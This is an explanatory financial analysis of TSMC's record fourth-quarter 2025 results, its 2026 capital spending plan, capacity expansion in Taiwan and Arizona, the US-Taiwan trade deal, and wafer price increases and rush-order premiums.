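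For the full year, TSMC's revenue rose 35.9% in US dollars, to $122 billion. In January 2025 the company had forecast growth in the mid-20s percent, which it raised to about 30% in July and close to the mid-30s in October. It was the second year in a row that TSMC had underestimated its sales. It ended the year with $98 billion in cash and marketable securities, almost twice its capital budget for 2026.

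### Which figures were records

Quarterly net income and revenue were records in either currency. Both margins also passed their peaks from the previous boom, although gross margin did so by only 0.1 percentage points.

| | Q4 2025 | Previous peak |
|---|---|---|
| Net income, Taiwan dollars | NT$505.7bn | NT$452.3bn (Q3 2025) |
| Net income, US dollars | about $16.3bn | about $15.1bn (Q3 2025) |
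| Revenue, Taiwan dollars | NT$1,046bn | NT$990bn (Q3 2025) |
| Revenue, US dollars | $33.7bn | $33.1bn (Q3 2025) |
| Gross margin | 62.3% | 62.2% (Q4 2022) |
| Operating margin | 54.0% | 52.0% (Q4 2022) |

The dollar profits in the table use each quarter's average exchange rate. News reports gave slightly lower figures for the fourth quarter because they used the rate on the day of the results. Lee, Hung and Lee (2026) put fourth-quarter profit at $16.01 billion in *TSMC Q4 profit jumps 35% to record, beats expectations*.

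Fourth-quarter revenue rose 5.7% from the third quarter in Taiwan dollars but only 1.9% in US dollars, because the Taiwan dollar had weakened. Nearly all of TSMC's customers pay in US dollars, so the smaller figure is a better guide to how much more they bought. One would expect such slow growth from a company whose most popular production lines were already full, though it still beat TSMC's October forecast of a 1% fall.

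### Nodes and markets

N5 remained the largest source of wafer revenue, but N3 grew fastest. N2 had just entered volume production, and TSMC did not yet report its share of that revenue.

| | Q4 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of wafer revenue** | | | |
| N3 | 26% | 23% | 28% |
| N5 | 34% | 37% | 35% |
| N7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| **Share of total revenue** | | | |
| HPC | 53% | 57% | 55% |
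| Smartphones | 35% | 30% | 32% |
| Cars | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Internet-connected devices | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If wafer revenue grew at the same rate as total revenue, N3 sales rose by almost 30% in one quarter while N5 sales were flat. Phones probably accounted for much of the N3 increase, since Apple's latest processors used N3. TSMC's smartphone revenue grew 11% from the third quarter and its HPC revenue grew 4%. Phones added more to sales in the record quarter than data-centre and computer chips did.

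Over the whole year the pattern was different. HPC revenue rose 48% and smartphone revenue 11%, and HPC provided nearly four-fifths of TSMC's growth.

### Why the accelerator share looks small

High-performance computing (HPC) brought in 58% of revenue in 2025, or about $71 billion. Wei put AI accelerators at a high-teens percentage of revenue, which implies $21 billion to $23 billion, less than a third of the HPC total.

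The gap comes mostly from TSMC's narrow definition of an accelerator, which Wei gave in January 2025 on the call transcribed in TSMC's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The definition covers GPUs and custom chips for training and running AI models in data centres, plus the controllers for their high-bandwidth memory. It leaves out the central processors in AI servers, the switches that connect those servers, and all the PC and console chips in the HPC category.

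Nvidia alone provided about 19% of TSMC's revenue, roughly the same share as all accelerators combined. Because the accelerator total also includes Google, Amazon and AMD accelerators, a good part of what Nvidia bought must have been something else, such as network switches, central processors and graphics chips for games.

Wei acknowledged in January 2026 that some of the demand TSMC calls "non-AI" is related to AI, and gave networking chips as an example. TrendForce reported in 2025 that AI made up over a third of TSMC's quarterly revenue when it included phones and other devices that run AI themselves, along with related segments. That measure is much looser, since a phone maker would need a new processor every year even without AI.

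The accelerator figure also suggests that TSMC missed a forecast. In January 2025 Wei expected accelerator revenue to double that year. It had been close to a mid-teens percentage of sales in 2024, or roughly $13 billion, so doubling would have taken it to about $26 billion. It probably grew by between 60% and 80%. The capacity shortage may explain the shortfall, which none of the analysts on the call asked about.

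### What raised the gross margin

Gross margin rose by 2.8 percentage points from the third quarter. Wendell Huang attributed the rise to cost improvements, a more favourable exchange rate and higher utilisation. He did not say how much each contributed, but his earlier remarks allow an estimate of the exchange rate's effect.

Huang had said on TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that about 75% of the company's production costs are in Taiwan dollars. When the Taiwan dollar weakens, each US dollar of sales converts into more Taiwan dollars, while most costs stay the same. His rule of thumb was that a 1% change in the exchange rate moves gross margin by about 0.4 points.

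The average exchange rate went from NT$29.91 per US dollar in the third quarter to NT$31.01 in the fourth, a change of 3.7%. By Huang's rule, that added about 1.5 percentage points to the margin, more than half of the increase. A simpler calculation, using only the 75% share of costs, gives 1.1 points. By either estimate, much of the improvement came from the exchange rate rather than from how well TSMC ran its fabs.

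Revenue rose by NT$56 billion from the third quarter, yet the cost of goods sold fell by NT$7 billion. Higher utilisation alone wouldn't normally reduce the total cost.

Cost improvements also explain most of the difference from TSMC's October forecast. The margin was 2.3 points above the forecast of about 60%. TSMC had assumed an exchange rate of NT$30.6, and the actual rate accounted for only half a point of the difference.

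Much of the saving came from getting more wafers out of existing equipment. TSMC did this partly by letting its N7, N5 and N3 lines support one another. It also used AI in its own fabs, and Wei said a resulting productivity gain of 1% or 2% was "free to TSMC".

Huang played down the role of prices. He told Brett Simpson of Arete Research that in the last few years price increases had only just covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour. Outsiders can't easily check this, because TSMC's accounts don't separate higher prices from a shift towards more expensive wafers.

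Operating margin, which also accounts for research and administrative costs, rose 3.4 points, more than gross margin did. Those costs grew more slowly than revenue, so their share of revenue fell from 8.9% to 8.4%.

### The drag from overseas fabs and N2

TSMC's new plants in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, lowered the company's average margin because they cost more to run than those in Taiwan and were still increasing production. The effect became noticeable in the second quarter of 2025, when it reduced the margin by slightly more than one percentage point.

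TSMC had expected overseas fabs to lower its 2025 gross margin by two to three percentage points, but in October it reduced the estimate to between one and two. It attributed the change to its larger overall scale. The overseas fabs were still expensive, but their costs were smaller relative to the company's increased sales. For the next several years, TSMC still forecast a reduction of two to three points, widening later to three to four.

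N2 production would add to this from the second half of 2026. Huang expected it to lower the full-year gross margin by two to three percentage points. If all of that effect fell in the second half, it would lower the margin for those six months by roughly four to six points. Over the year, it would reduce gross profit by $3 billion to $5 billion, assuming revenue grew by close to 30%, as TSMC forecast.

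Huang expected three things to offset some of the pressure on margins. Utilisation would rise moderately, and N3's margin would catch up with the company average. Depreciation would grow by a high-teens percentage, much more slowly than revenue, so it would take a smaller share of sales.

There was reason to think Huang was being cautious. A year earlier he had warned of pressure from overseas costs, inflation and preparations for N2 that added up to at least four points of gross margin, but gross margin rose by 3.8 points in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's operating margin had reached 60.3%. N2 still supplied only 3% of wafer revenue that quarter, though, so the result is little evidence for or against his N2 warning.

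Huang also raised TSMC's long-term target for gross margin from "53% and higher" to "56% and higher". The target covers weak years as well as strong ones. It was still more than six percentage points below the fourth-quarter margin, which suggests that management was not counting on its fabs staying that full.

### First-quarter guidance

For the first quarter of 2026, TSMC forecast revenue of $34.6 billion to $35.8 billion. The midpoint was 4% higher than fourth-quarter revenue and 38% higher than revenue a year earlier.

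TSMC expected the first quarter to set another record, which was unusual because phone makers buy fewer chips after the holiday season. A year earlier, it had forecast a 5.5% fall for the same quarter.

TSMC forecast a gross margin of 63% to 65% and an operating margin of 54% to 56%. Huang attributed the expected rise in gross margin, 1.7 points at the midpoint, mainly to cost improvements and higher utilisation. He didn't mention the exchange rate, but the forecast assumed a weaker Taiwan dollar, at NT$31.6 per US dollar. By his rule, this would account for almost half of the rise.

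Operating margin reached 58.1% in the first quarter, about two points above the top of the forecast range.

### Analysts and markets

Analysts had expected a record profit, but a smaller one. TSMC beat the NT$478.4 billion estimate from the data company LSEG by almost 6%, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC smashes forecasts with record profit as it rides AI boom* (2026). LSEG's estimate gives more weight to analysts with better track records. In *TSMC Ends 2025 With a Bang as AI Keeps Boosting Profits*, Qin (2026) instead used the NT$465.83 billion average compiled by FactSet, another data company, which TSMC beat by nearly 9%.

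Qin thought the results should ease some of investors' fears of overspending and an AI bubble. She reported that Citi expected TSMC's revenue to reach at least $300 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 20% a year from 2025.

Share prices rose across the industry on 15 January. Newsday (2026) carried these gains from the US market:

| Company | Business | Rise on 15 January |
|---|---|---|
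| KLA | Chip inspection equipment | 7.7% |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment | 5.7% |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 5.4% |
| TSMC | Foundry | 4.4% |
| Nvidia | AI accelerators | 2.1% |

The three equipment makers gained more than TSMC, which suggests that investors cared at least as much about the new capital budget as about the profit. TSMC budgeted up to $56 billion. Analysts had expected about $46 billion, according to RTÉ's *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC plans to spend more*.

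ASML's shares rose by as much as 7.6% in Amsterdam to a record, taking its market value to about €453 billion ($527 billion). Only two other European companies, LVMH and Novo Nordisk, had ever passed $500 billion, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. ASML had previously forecast that its sales would grow little in 2026 or, at worst, stay flat. Citi's analysts thought that TSMC's plans improved ASML's prospects mainly for 2027 and beyond, RTÉ reported.

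Two weeks later ASML (2026) forecast 2026 sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, 4% to 19% more than its 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. TSMC's budget probably contributed to the better outlook, but so did memory makers, which were also expanding.

TSMC's shares rose 3% in Taipei on 16 January to close at a record NT$1,740. They accounted for about 400 of the 598 points that the main Taiwanese share index gained that day, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex up almost 2% as TSMC boosted by strong results* (2026). Alex Huang, an analyst at Mega International Investment Services, said that Taiwan's new trade deal with the United States, which cut the US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, had also eased investors' uncertainty.

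## 15 January 2026: the plan to spend $52 billion to $56 billion

TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and even the low end would have been a record. Wang's *TSMC plans record expenditure to meet AI demand* (2026) put the increase over the $40.9 billion spent in 2025 at 27% to 37%. Some headlines gave only the top of the range. TrendForce's *TSMC Q1 Revenue Guidance Hits $35.8B, Up 38% YoY* (2026), for example, announced a "Record $56B Capex".

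The official transcript of the January earnings call sometimes misprints the range as "TWD52 billion to TWD56 billion", which would be less than US$2 billion. TSMC gave the budget in US dollars in its press release that day.

In 2022 and 2023, TSMC spent less than it had planned, and in July 2026 it raised that year's budget well above the January figures.

TSMC didn't need to borrow for the plan. Its operations generated about NT$2.3 trillion (more than $70 billion) in cash in 2025, enough to cover the top of the range.

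### How TSMC divided the money

Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, broke down the budget in percentages. Each dollar range below runs from the lower percentage of $52 billion to the higher percentage of $56 billion.

| Purpose | Share of budget | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced process technologies | 70% to 80% | $36bn to $45bn |
| Specialty technologies | about 10% | $5bn to $6bn |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others | 10% to 20% | $5bn to $11bn |

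The shares for advanced nodes and for packaging and testing can't both be at the top of their ranges. Specialty technologies take about 10%, so 80% for advanced nodes would leave only about 10% for packaging and testing.

TSMC didn't divide the spending in the first row by node, but most of it probably went to N2 and later processes, because the company was reserving its new buildings for them. Specialty technologies, which have little to do with the AI shortage, are processes adapted to particular uses, such as chips for cars, industrial equipment and internet-connected devices.

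Packaging, testing and masks had also received 10% to 20% of capex in 2025, so their range rose from $4–8 billion to $5–11 billion only because total capex rose. Laura Chen of Citigroup asked whether TSMC would concentrate on stacking dies or on packaging chips on large rectangular panels. Huang said only that TSMC was investing where customers needed it. He expected advanced packaging to grow faster than the company overall and to reach a low-teens percentage of 2026 revenue. Based on TSMC's sales forecast, that would be roughly $17 billion to $21 billion, compared with a little over $12 billion in 2025.

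### The budget as a share of sales

The budget was much larger than in 2025, but so was the company. TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30% in US dollars:

2025: $40.9bn ÷ $122bn = 33.5%

2026: $54bn ÷ ($122bn × 1.30) = $54bn ÷ $158.6bn = 34.0%

TSMC planned to spend 33% to 35% of its sales, and the midpoint of that range was almost the same share as the year before. In 2021, at the start of the previous expansion, the share was 53%.

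In October 2025 Huang had said that revenue would grow faster than capex if TSMC did its job well. But at the midpoint of the January range, capex would grow 32%, slightly faster than revenue. TSMC would have to spend less than about $53 billion for revenue to grow faster than capex.

The stable ratio makes the plan look less extreme, but it is a poor measure of the risk because it compares the spending with sales in the same year. The new fabs would depend on sales several years later.

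### The growth TSMC was planning for

C.C. Wei, the chief executive, forecast that TSMC's total revenue would grow by close to 25% a year in US dollars from 2024 to 2029, and its revenue from AI accelerators by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties. A year earlier, TSMC had forecast average annual growth of about 20% for total revenue, according to Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings*, and about 45% for accelerators.

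Small differences in a growth rate add up over five years. This table applies the old and new rates to 2024 revenue, taking "mid-to-high fifties" as 55% to 58%:

| | 2024 | 2029, old forecast | 2029, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $90bn | $224bn | $275bn |
| AI accelerators | about $13bn | about $83bn | $116bn to $128bn |
| Everything else | about $77bn | about $141bn | $147bn to $159bn |

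Accelerators account for most of the difference between the two forecasts. But TSMC was also counting on the rest of its business, which would have to grow by about 14% to 16% a year, roughly doubling. Some of that business, such as chips for network switches, also depends on AI.

The overall forecast was less ambitious than it looks. Revenue had grown by 36% in 2025, and TSMC expected it to grow by nearly 30% more in 2026. After that, it would need to grow by only about 20% a year to reach $275 billion in 2029. Wei told analysts "we used to be conservative, you know that", hinting that the forecast might be low.

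The accelerator forecast allowed for less of a slowdown. TSMC's revenue from accelerators was $21 billion to $23 billion in 2025, and it would have to grow 50% to 57% a year for four more years to meet the forecast.

TSMC also expected to grow about twice as fast as the industry as a whole. It forecast 14% growth in 2026 for the business of making, packaging and testing logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

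Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how much computing the accelerator forecast would support. He estimated that the number of tokens AI models process was growing by 15% a quarter, or about 75% a year. Wei replied that Nvidia's chips roughly doubled or tripled in performance with each generation, and that he had lost track of how many tokens they could handle. TSMC had forecast accelerator sales, but it offered no way to convert that forecast into computing power.

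### Why N2 capacity costs more than N3

A 32% larger budget buys less than 32% more capacity, because capacity costs more with newer processes. TSMC measures that cost as the capital needed to produce 1,000 wafers a month. Huang said it was "substantially higher" for N2 than for N3 and would be higher still for A14. He blamed more expensive tools and a more complex process, but gave no figures.

Much of the complexity comes from a new kind of transistor. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel. In N3, the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate covers three of its sides. In N2, the channel is a stack of flat sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet, which gives it better control of the current. SemiWiki puts the benefit at 10% to 15% more performance at the same power, or 25% to 30% less power at the same performance.

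These nanosheet transistors are harder to make. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and cuts them into narrow stacks. It then etches away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon, and fills the tiny gaps with gate material.

Extra steps raise the capital cost because each one occupies a machine. Suppose a fab makes 50,000 wafers a month and each wafer goes through a certain type of machine 20 times. The fab needs enough of those machines for 1 million passes a month. If a new process requires 24 passes per wafer, the fab needs enough for 1.2 million, or 20% more machines for the same number of wafers.

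Each EUV lithography step adds about $350 million in capital cost for every 100,000 wafers a month, according to an estimate by the equipment maker Applied Materials cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer*. N3 allows up to 25 EUV layers, which would cost almost $9 billion at that rate. These figures are only a rough guide, because the estimate predates N2 production and few if any N3 chips need all 25 layers.

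Higher costs per wafer can absorb much of a budget increase. If capacity cost 25% more per wafer than the year before (an invented figure), spending 32% more would buy only about 6% more capacity. According to Huang, TSMC's overseas fabs and general inflation also raised spending.

Counting wafers understates what customers get, because an N2 wafer holds more transistors than an N3 wafer. When Sunny Lin of UBS brought up the rising cost per transistor, Wei answered that performance was improving faster than cost.

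TSMC also has longer to recover the money than it used to. Lin said a node's revenue once peaked in its second or third year of volume production, but now stays high into the fourth or fifth. Wei explained that new groups of customers keep arriving after the first. If N2 follows the same pattern, its lines could still be busy after TSMC has finished writing off the machines, when the lines are most profitable.

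### Most of the output would come in 2028 and 2029

Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked whether the budget could bring supply and demand closer to balance in 2027. Wei replied that the new spending would contribute "almost none" of 2026's output and "a little bit" of 2027's. He was looking to 2028 and 2029 for a significant increase in capacity, and hoped the gap would narrow then.

On the April call, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. A fab begun at the start of 2026 would therefore open in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

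Some of the money would add capacity sooner than that, because TSMC could spend it on tools for buildings it had already finished, such as the second Arizona fab. These projects probably make up most of Wei's "little bit".

The plans for N2 that TSMC presented at its technology symposium later in 2026 fit this timetable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, the company intended to increase the combined capacity of N2 and its variant A16 by 70% a year through 2028. Relying on unconfirmed reports about N3's first year, Tom's Hardware estimated that N2 capacity would reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Growth of 70% a year would take that to about 150,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 a year later, so TSMC would add far more capacity in 2028 than in 2027.

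Lu, an experienced analyst, thought Wei had meant that capex itself would rise mainly in 2028 and 2029. Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, corrected him, saying that spending was rising in 2026 and the capacity would follow.

Lu then suggested that TSMC might spend $200 billion over three years. Huang said only that the total would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion spent in the previous three. If TSMC spent $54 billion in 2026, it would have to spend an average of $73 billion in each of the next two years to reach Lu's figure.

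### More wafers from existing fabs

Wei said TSMC would concentrate in 2026 and 2027 on getting more wafers from the machines it already had. Tom's Hardware describes how TSMC uses software to reduce the time machines spend waiting for wafers or being cleaned and serviced. One system schedules work so that fewer machines stand idle. Another monitors the chambers where wafers are processed and works out when they actually need cleaning. AI also helps engineers check new machines, which has cut the time needed to get them ready for volume production by more than 20%.

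The percentage gains are small but useful. A 2% improvement at a fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month would add 2,000 wafers a month. Under the earlier assumptions, that would be enough for 44,000 accelerators, if customers could also get the memory and packaging.

Converting N5 lines to N3 gives TSMC more N3 wafers, which are the scarcest. Tom's Hardware reports that N3 uses 85% to 90% of the same tools as N5, so TSMC has to buy relatively few new ones. The conversion is also convenient because TSMC makes much of its N5 and N3 output at one site, Fab 18 in Tainan, which has four sections for each node.

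TSMC had already warned in January 2025 that further conversions and preparations for N2 would together reduce that year's gross margin by about one percentage point.

Converting N5 lines could help TSMC supply the next generation of accelerators. The main drawback is that each converted line makes fewer N5 wafers, which Nvidia still needed for its current generation, the Blackwell GPUs.

TSMC can also share work between lines for different nodes without permanently converting them. If a suitable machine on an N7 line has spare time, TSMC can use it for some of the steps in making an N5 or N3 wafer. This helps most when one type of machine is limiting the whole line's output.

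TSMC was also cutting back its oldest production. Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked about Taiwanese press reports that it might stop making 8-inch (200 mm) wafers and convert some older 12-inch lines to packaging. Wei confirmed that TSMC was reducing 6-inch and 8-inch capacity, but he did not confirm the rest of the reports. In April, TSMC said it would close two of these older fabs and use the space to support leading-edge production.

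The company was also speeding up work on fabs already under way in Taiwan and Arizona. The second Arizona fab had been due to start volume production in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026), but TSMC moved the start to the second half of 2027. Customers would get wafers earlier, though the fab would be no larger.

Simpson had heard that TSMC was struggling to train engineers quickly enough in Taiwan and the United States, and he asked how serious the shortage was. Wei didn't answer that part of his question.

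### Where TSMC was building

Wei went through the company's main construction sites on the call:

| Site | Position on 15 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 in volume production since the fourth quarter of 2025; more N2 sections in preparation |
| Arizona, first fab | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building complete; tools due in 2026; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
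| Arizona, third fab | Under construction |
| Arizona, fourth fab and first packaging plant | Applying for permits |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Specialty chips; in volume production since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | Construction begun; no fixed technology or schedule |
| Dresden, Germany | Specialty fab under construction; production date dependent on customers and the market |

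Focus Taiwan reported that the third Arizona fab would receive tools in 2026, but the transcript shows that Wei was talking about the second.

Wei told Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan that most of the new capacity was still in Taiwan. In April he explained that TSMC starts each new node there because the fabs have to work closely with its research teams. SemiWiki expected the Hsinchu fab alone to produce 20,000 to 25,000 N2 wafers a month early on.

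Taiwan's economy ministry responded the same day to Wei's concern about electricity, saying there was "no need to worry", Focus Taiwan reported. The ministry cited its projections for 2032 but did not publish the numbers behind them.

The Japanese and German projects had little bearing on the AI shortage in January. The first Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab were for specialty chips, and TSMC didn't choose N3 for the second Kumamoto fab until April.

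Arizona mattered more, because TSMC's largest AI customers are American and many of them wanted chips made in the United States. Wei said defect density there was almost as low as in Taiwan. TSMC had promised to invest $165 billion at the site, enough for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Once these were complete, about 30% of TSMC's capacity for N2 and newer nodes would be in Arizona. Hariharan asked when that would be, but Wei didn't give a date.

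TSMC was also buying land to expand. On 7 January it was the only bidder at a state auction, where it paid $197.25 million for 902 acres next to its existing site of more than 1,100 acres, CoStar News (2026) reported.

### Did the US-Taiwan trade agreement shape the plan?

The United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement on the day TSMC reported its results. Under the agreement, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide credit guarantees for at least another $250 billion. It also offered chipmakers a benefit under Section 232, a US law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds.

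According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, a Taiwanese company building a US fab can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties. After the company completes the fab, the limit falls to 1.5 times. For a fab designed to make 100,000 wafers a month, for instance, the company could import the equivalent of 250,000 a month duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. The terms encourage a company to keep starting new US fabs.

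The department's fact sheet doesn't mention TSMC or set a number of fabs. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC would build at least five more fabs in Arizona, while Bloomberg said at least four, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan-U.S. Trade Deal Cuts Tariffs from 20% to 15%* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the $250 billion included $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025.

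Wei didn't mention the agreement in his remarks on Arizona. He attributed the faster schedule to customers' demand for AI chips and thanked the US federal, state and city governments for their support. TSMC was already planning the land purchase in October, when it told investors that it was close to securing a second plot, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Political influence is still possible, because the two governments had been negotiating for months before they signed.

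The US government wanted TSMC to go further. Lutnick said he aimed to move about 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and capacity to the United States, and that companies that didn't build there could face tariffs of up to 100%. He also expected TSMC "to come in huge", according to Transport Topics' *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking*.

At first the agreement's tariff exemption was worth little to makers of AI chips, because the 25% tariff that the United States had imposed on some advanced chips in January did not apply to those going to American data centres. Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the data-centre exemption was still in place in late August, and that the government had not published a review, due on 1 July, of whether to keep it. The agreement mainly protected TSMC and its customers against a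 possible broader tariff.

The January agreement may have had more effect on TSMC's later promises. When the company added $100 billion to its Arizona plan in July, the U.S. Department of Commerce credited the agreement in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The government had an interest in claiming credit, but the timing makes some influence plausible.

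The agreement probably had little effect on the 2026 budget. In January TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth of the six Arizona fabs it had already promised, so it was unlikely to spend much that year on a seventh.

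## Early 2026: higher prices and premiums for rush orders

TSMC's new fabs would add little capacity before 2028, so in early 2026 customers were competing for what already existed, and some were willing to pay extra for it. News reports put the price increases at 3% to 100%. Most of the spread comes from mixing up three measures.

| Measure | Reported increase | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| List price of a wafer on a given node | 3% to 10% in 2026 | Every customer of that node, in varying amounts |
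| Average revenue per wafer across all nodes | About 20% a year | Mainly customers moving to newer nodes |
| Hot-run premium | 50% to 100% above the normal price | Customers who want a batch rushed |

### List prices

TSMC negotiates prices privately, so outsiders rely on what customers, suppliers and analysts tell the press. By those accounts, the company began warning customers in September 2025 that it would raise prices for N5 and newer nodes every year for four years, starting in January 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025), which summarises Taiwanese press reports, put the average increase at 3% to 5%. Four such increases would compound to 13% to 22%.

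Other estimates of the 2026 price increase were higher. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025) cited analysts who expected 3% to 10%, depending on the node. The increase may also have depended on the type of chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, phone processors would cost 5% more, central processors 7% more and large AI chips 10% more. Customers who also bought older nodes might get better terms, which would help TSMC keep its older fabs busy.

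In May, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relayed a report that N3 prices would rise again in the second half of the year, by up to 15%. In June, Culpan reported in *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* that prices were rising by roughly 5% to 10% for N7 and all more advanced nodes. His sources gave him conflicting figures, which he took as a sign that the increase varied between customers, nodes and products.

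Culpan estimated that an average price rise of 5% in the second half could add two percentage points or more to the full-year gross margin, which looks too high. He expected the rise to apply to about $70 billion of sales, which would bring in about $3.5 billion. On annual revenue of about $160 billion, that would raise the margin by less than one point.

CNA (2026) reported that Nikkei Asia's sources described a basic price increase of 5% to 10% for 2027. According to Evertiq (2026), two people told Reuters much the same and said the increase would cover the rising cost of materials, equipment and factories outside Taiwan.

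Customers who wanted more HPC capacity than they had ordered would reportedly pay a further 10% to 15%. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) adds the two increases to get 25%, but that figure would apply only to the additional wafers. Suppose a customer has ordered 10,000 wafers and asks for 2,000 more. If every wafer costs 10% more and the extra ones cost another 15% of the old price, the average increase is 12.5%.

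By November chip designers were hearing of even larger increases. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that they should expect to pay 10% to more than 20% extra for wafers in 2027. But that range covered other foundries as well as TSMC, and TrendForce expected the sharpest increases for 8-inch wafers, which AI accelerators don't use.

### Average revenue per wafer

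The analyst Brett Simpson estimated on TSMC's January earnings call that the company's average wafer price had risen by about 20% for a second year in a row. He asked whether investors should now treat that as normal.

TSMC's published figures roughly support his estimate. In 2023 it had revenue of $69.3 billion and shipped 12.0 million wafers, or about $5,800 per wafer. In 2025 it had revenue of $122 billion and expected to ship 14 million to 15 million wafers, or $8,100 to $8,700 each. Average revenue per wafer thus rose 19% to 23% a year, though these figures include revenue from packaging and other services.

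An average price can rise this fast even if no individual price changes. Suppose a foundry sells 75 wafers from an old node at $5,000 each and 25 from a new node at $20,000. Its average price is $8,750. The next year it sells 65 wafers from the old node and 35 from the new one at the same prices, and the average rises 17% to $10,250. If both prices also rose 3%, the average would rise about 21%.

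Simpson put the shift to newer nodes first, ahead of price rises and the cost of overseas fabs. Wendell Huang replied that each new node costs more than the last, so the average would keep rising. He didn't answer Simpson's question about whether the first-quarter forecast included higher prices for the leading nodes.

### Tracing the 100% premium

Hot runs existed before this shortage. In July 2024, DIGITIMES reported that Chinese customers were willing to pay 40% extra for "super hot runs", an especially fast version of the service.

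The larger figure comes from JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan, but most readers saw it second or third hand. In an article on the technology site Wccftech, *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, Zuhair reported that customers would pay premiums of up to 100%. He credited the analysis to Hariharan and cited a social media post by Jukan as his source. Zuhair didn't say what share of wafers was involved. He assumed that Nvidia and AMD were among the customers, but acknowledged that JPMorgan hadn't named any.

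A different Wccftech article, Sohail's *TSMC’s 3nm Capacity Will Almost Reach Its Limit By 2026*, gives a better account. It cites Taiwan's Commercial Times on a JPMorgan supply-chain survey, which found that some customers had offered 50% to 100% more than the normal price to secure delivery times, and that these orders took up only 10% of capacity. Fudzilla's *TSMC squeezes chip supply as AI giants fight for N3 capacity* gave similar figures on 11 November 2025, so the claim is at least two months older than TSMC's January results.

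The 10% of "total capacity" that Sohail mentions is probably 10% of N3, the node both he and Fudzilla were writing about. TrendForce's May article put N3's capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026, so about 13,000 a month would be rushed. Sohail can't mean 10% of all TSMC's capacity, because the company could make more than 17 million wafers in 2025, and a tenth of that is over 140,000 a month, more than N3's entire capacity.

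*JPM APAC Technology* (2026), a 14 January note from J.P. Morgan itself, also refers to "current ~10% expedited orders at significantly higher prices" and assumes that these orders will decline during the year. The note deserves some caution because it comes from the sales desk rather than the research department and circulates as an anonymous repost. None of these accounts names a customer that paid for a hot run, and TSMC hasn't published a figure.

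JPMorgan's analysts evidently believed that customers were paying premiums for rush orders, not just offering to, since they included these orders in their margin forecasts. According to Deep News' *AI Sets Strong Growth Path Again!*, the analysts thought the orders could lift TSMC's gross margin to 62% or 63% in the first half of 2026.

The effect on TSMC's sales would have been modest. If a tenth of N3 wafers sold for 50% to 100% more, N3 revenue would be 5% to 10% higher. N3 supplied 28% of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter, so total wafer revenue would be 1% to 3% higher.

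### Rushing one batch delays the others

A hot run saves time mostly by cutting the wait between steps. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and at many of them it waits for a machine to finish other work. Staff move a rushed batch to the front of each queue, so every batch it passes waits a little longer.

Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues, helps to estimate the delay:

work in progress = output rate × cycle time

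Work in progress is the number of unfinished wafers in the fab, and cycle time is how long a wafer takes from start to finish. A line that completes 100,000 wafers a month with an average cycle time of three months has 300,000 unfinished wafers in it.

Changing the order of the batches doesn't make the machines faster. If the fab still completes 100,000 wafers a month and starts the same number, the work in progress stays at 300,000 and the average cycle stays at three months. When some batches finish sooner, the others must finish later. If a share f of the wafers takes only 1.5 months, the rest take:

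(3 − 1.5f) / (1 − f) months

This table uses those invented figures, which are not TSMC's:

| Share of wafers rushed | Cycle time for the rest | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.08 months | about 2 days |
| 10% | 3.17 months | about 5 days |
| 30% | 3.64 months | about 20 days |
| 50% | 4.50 months | about 46 days |

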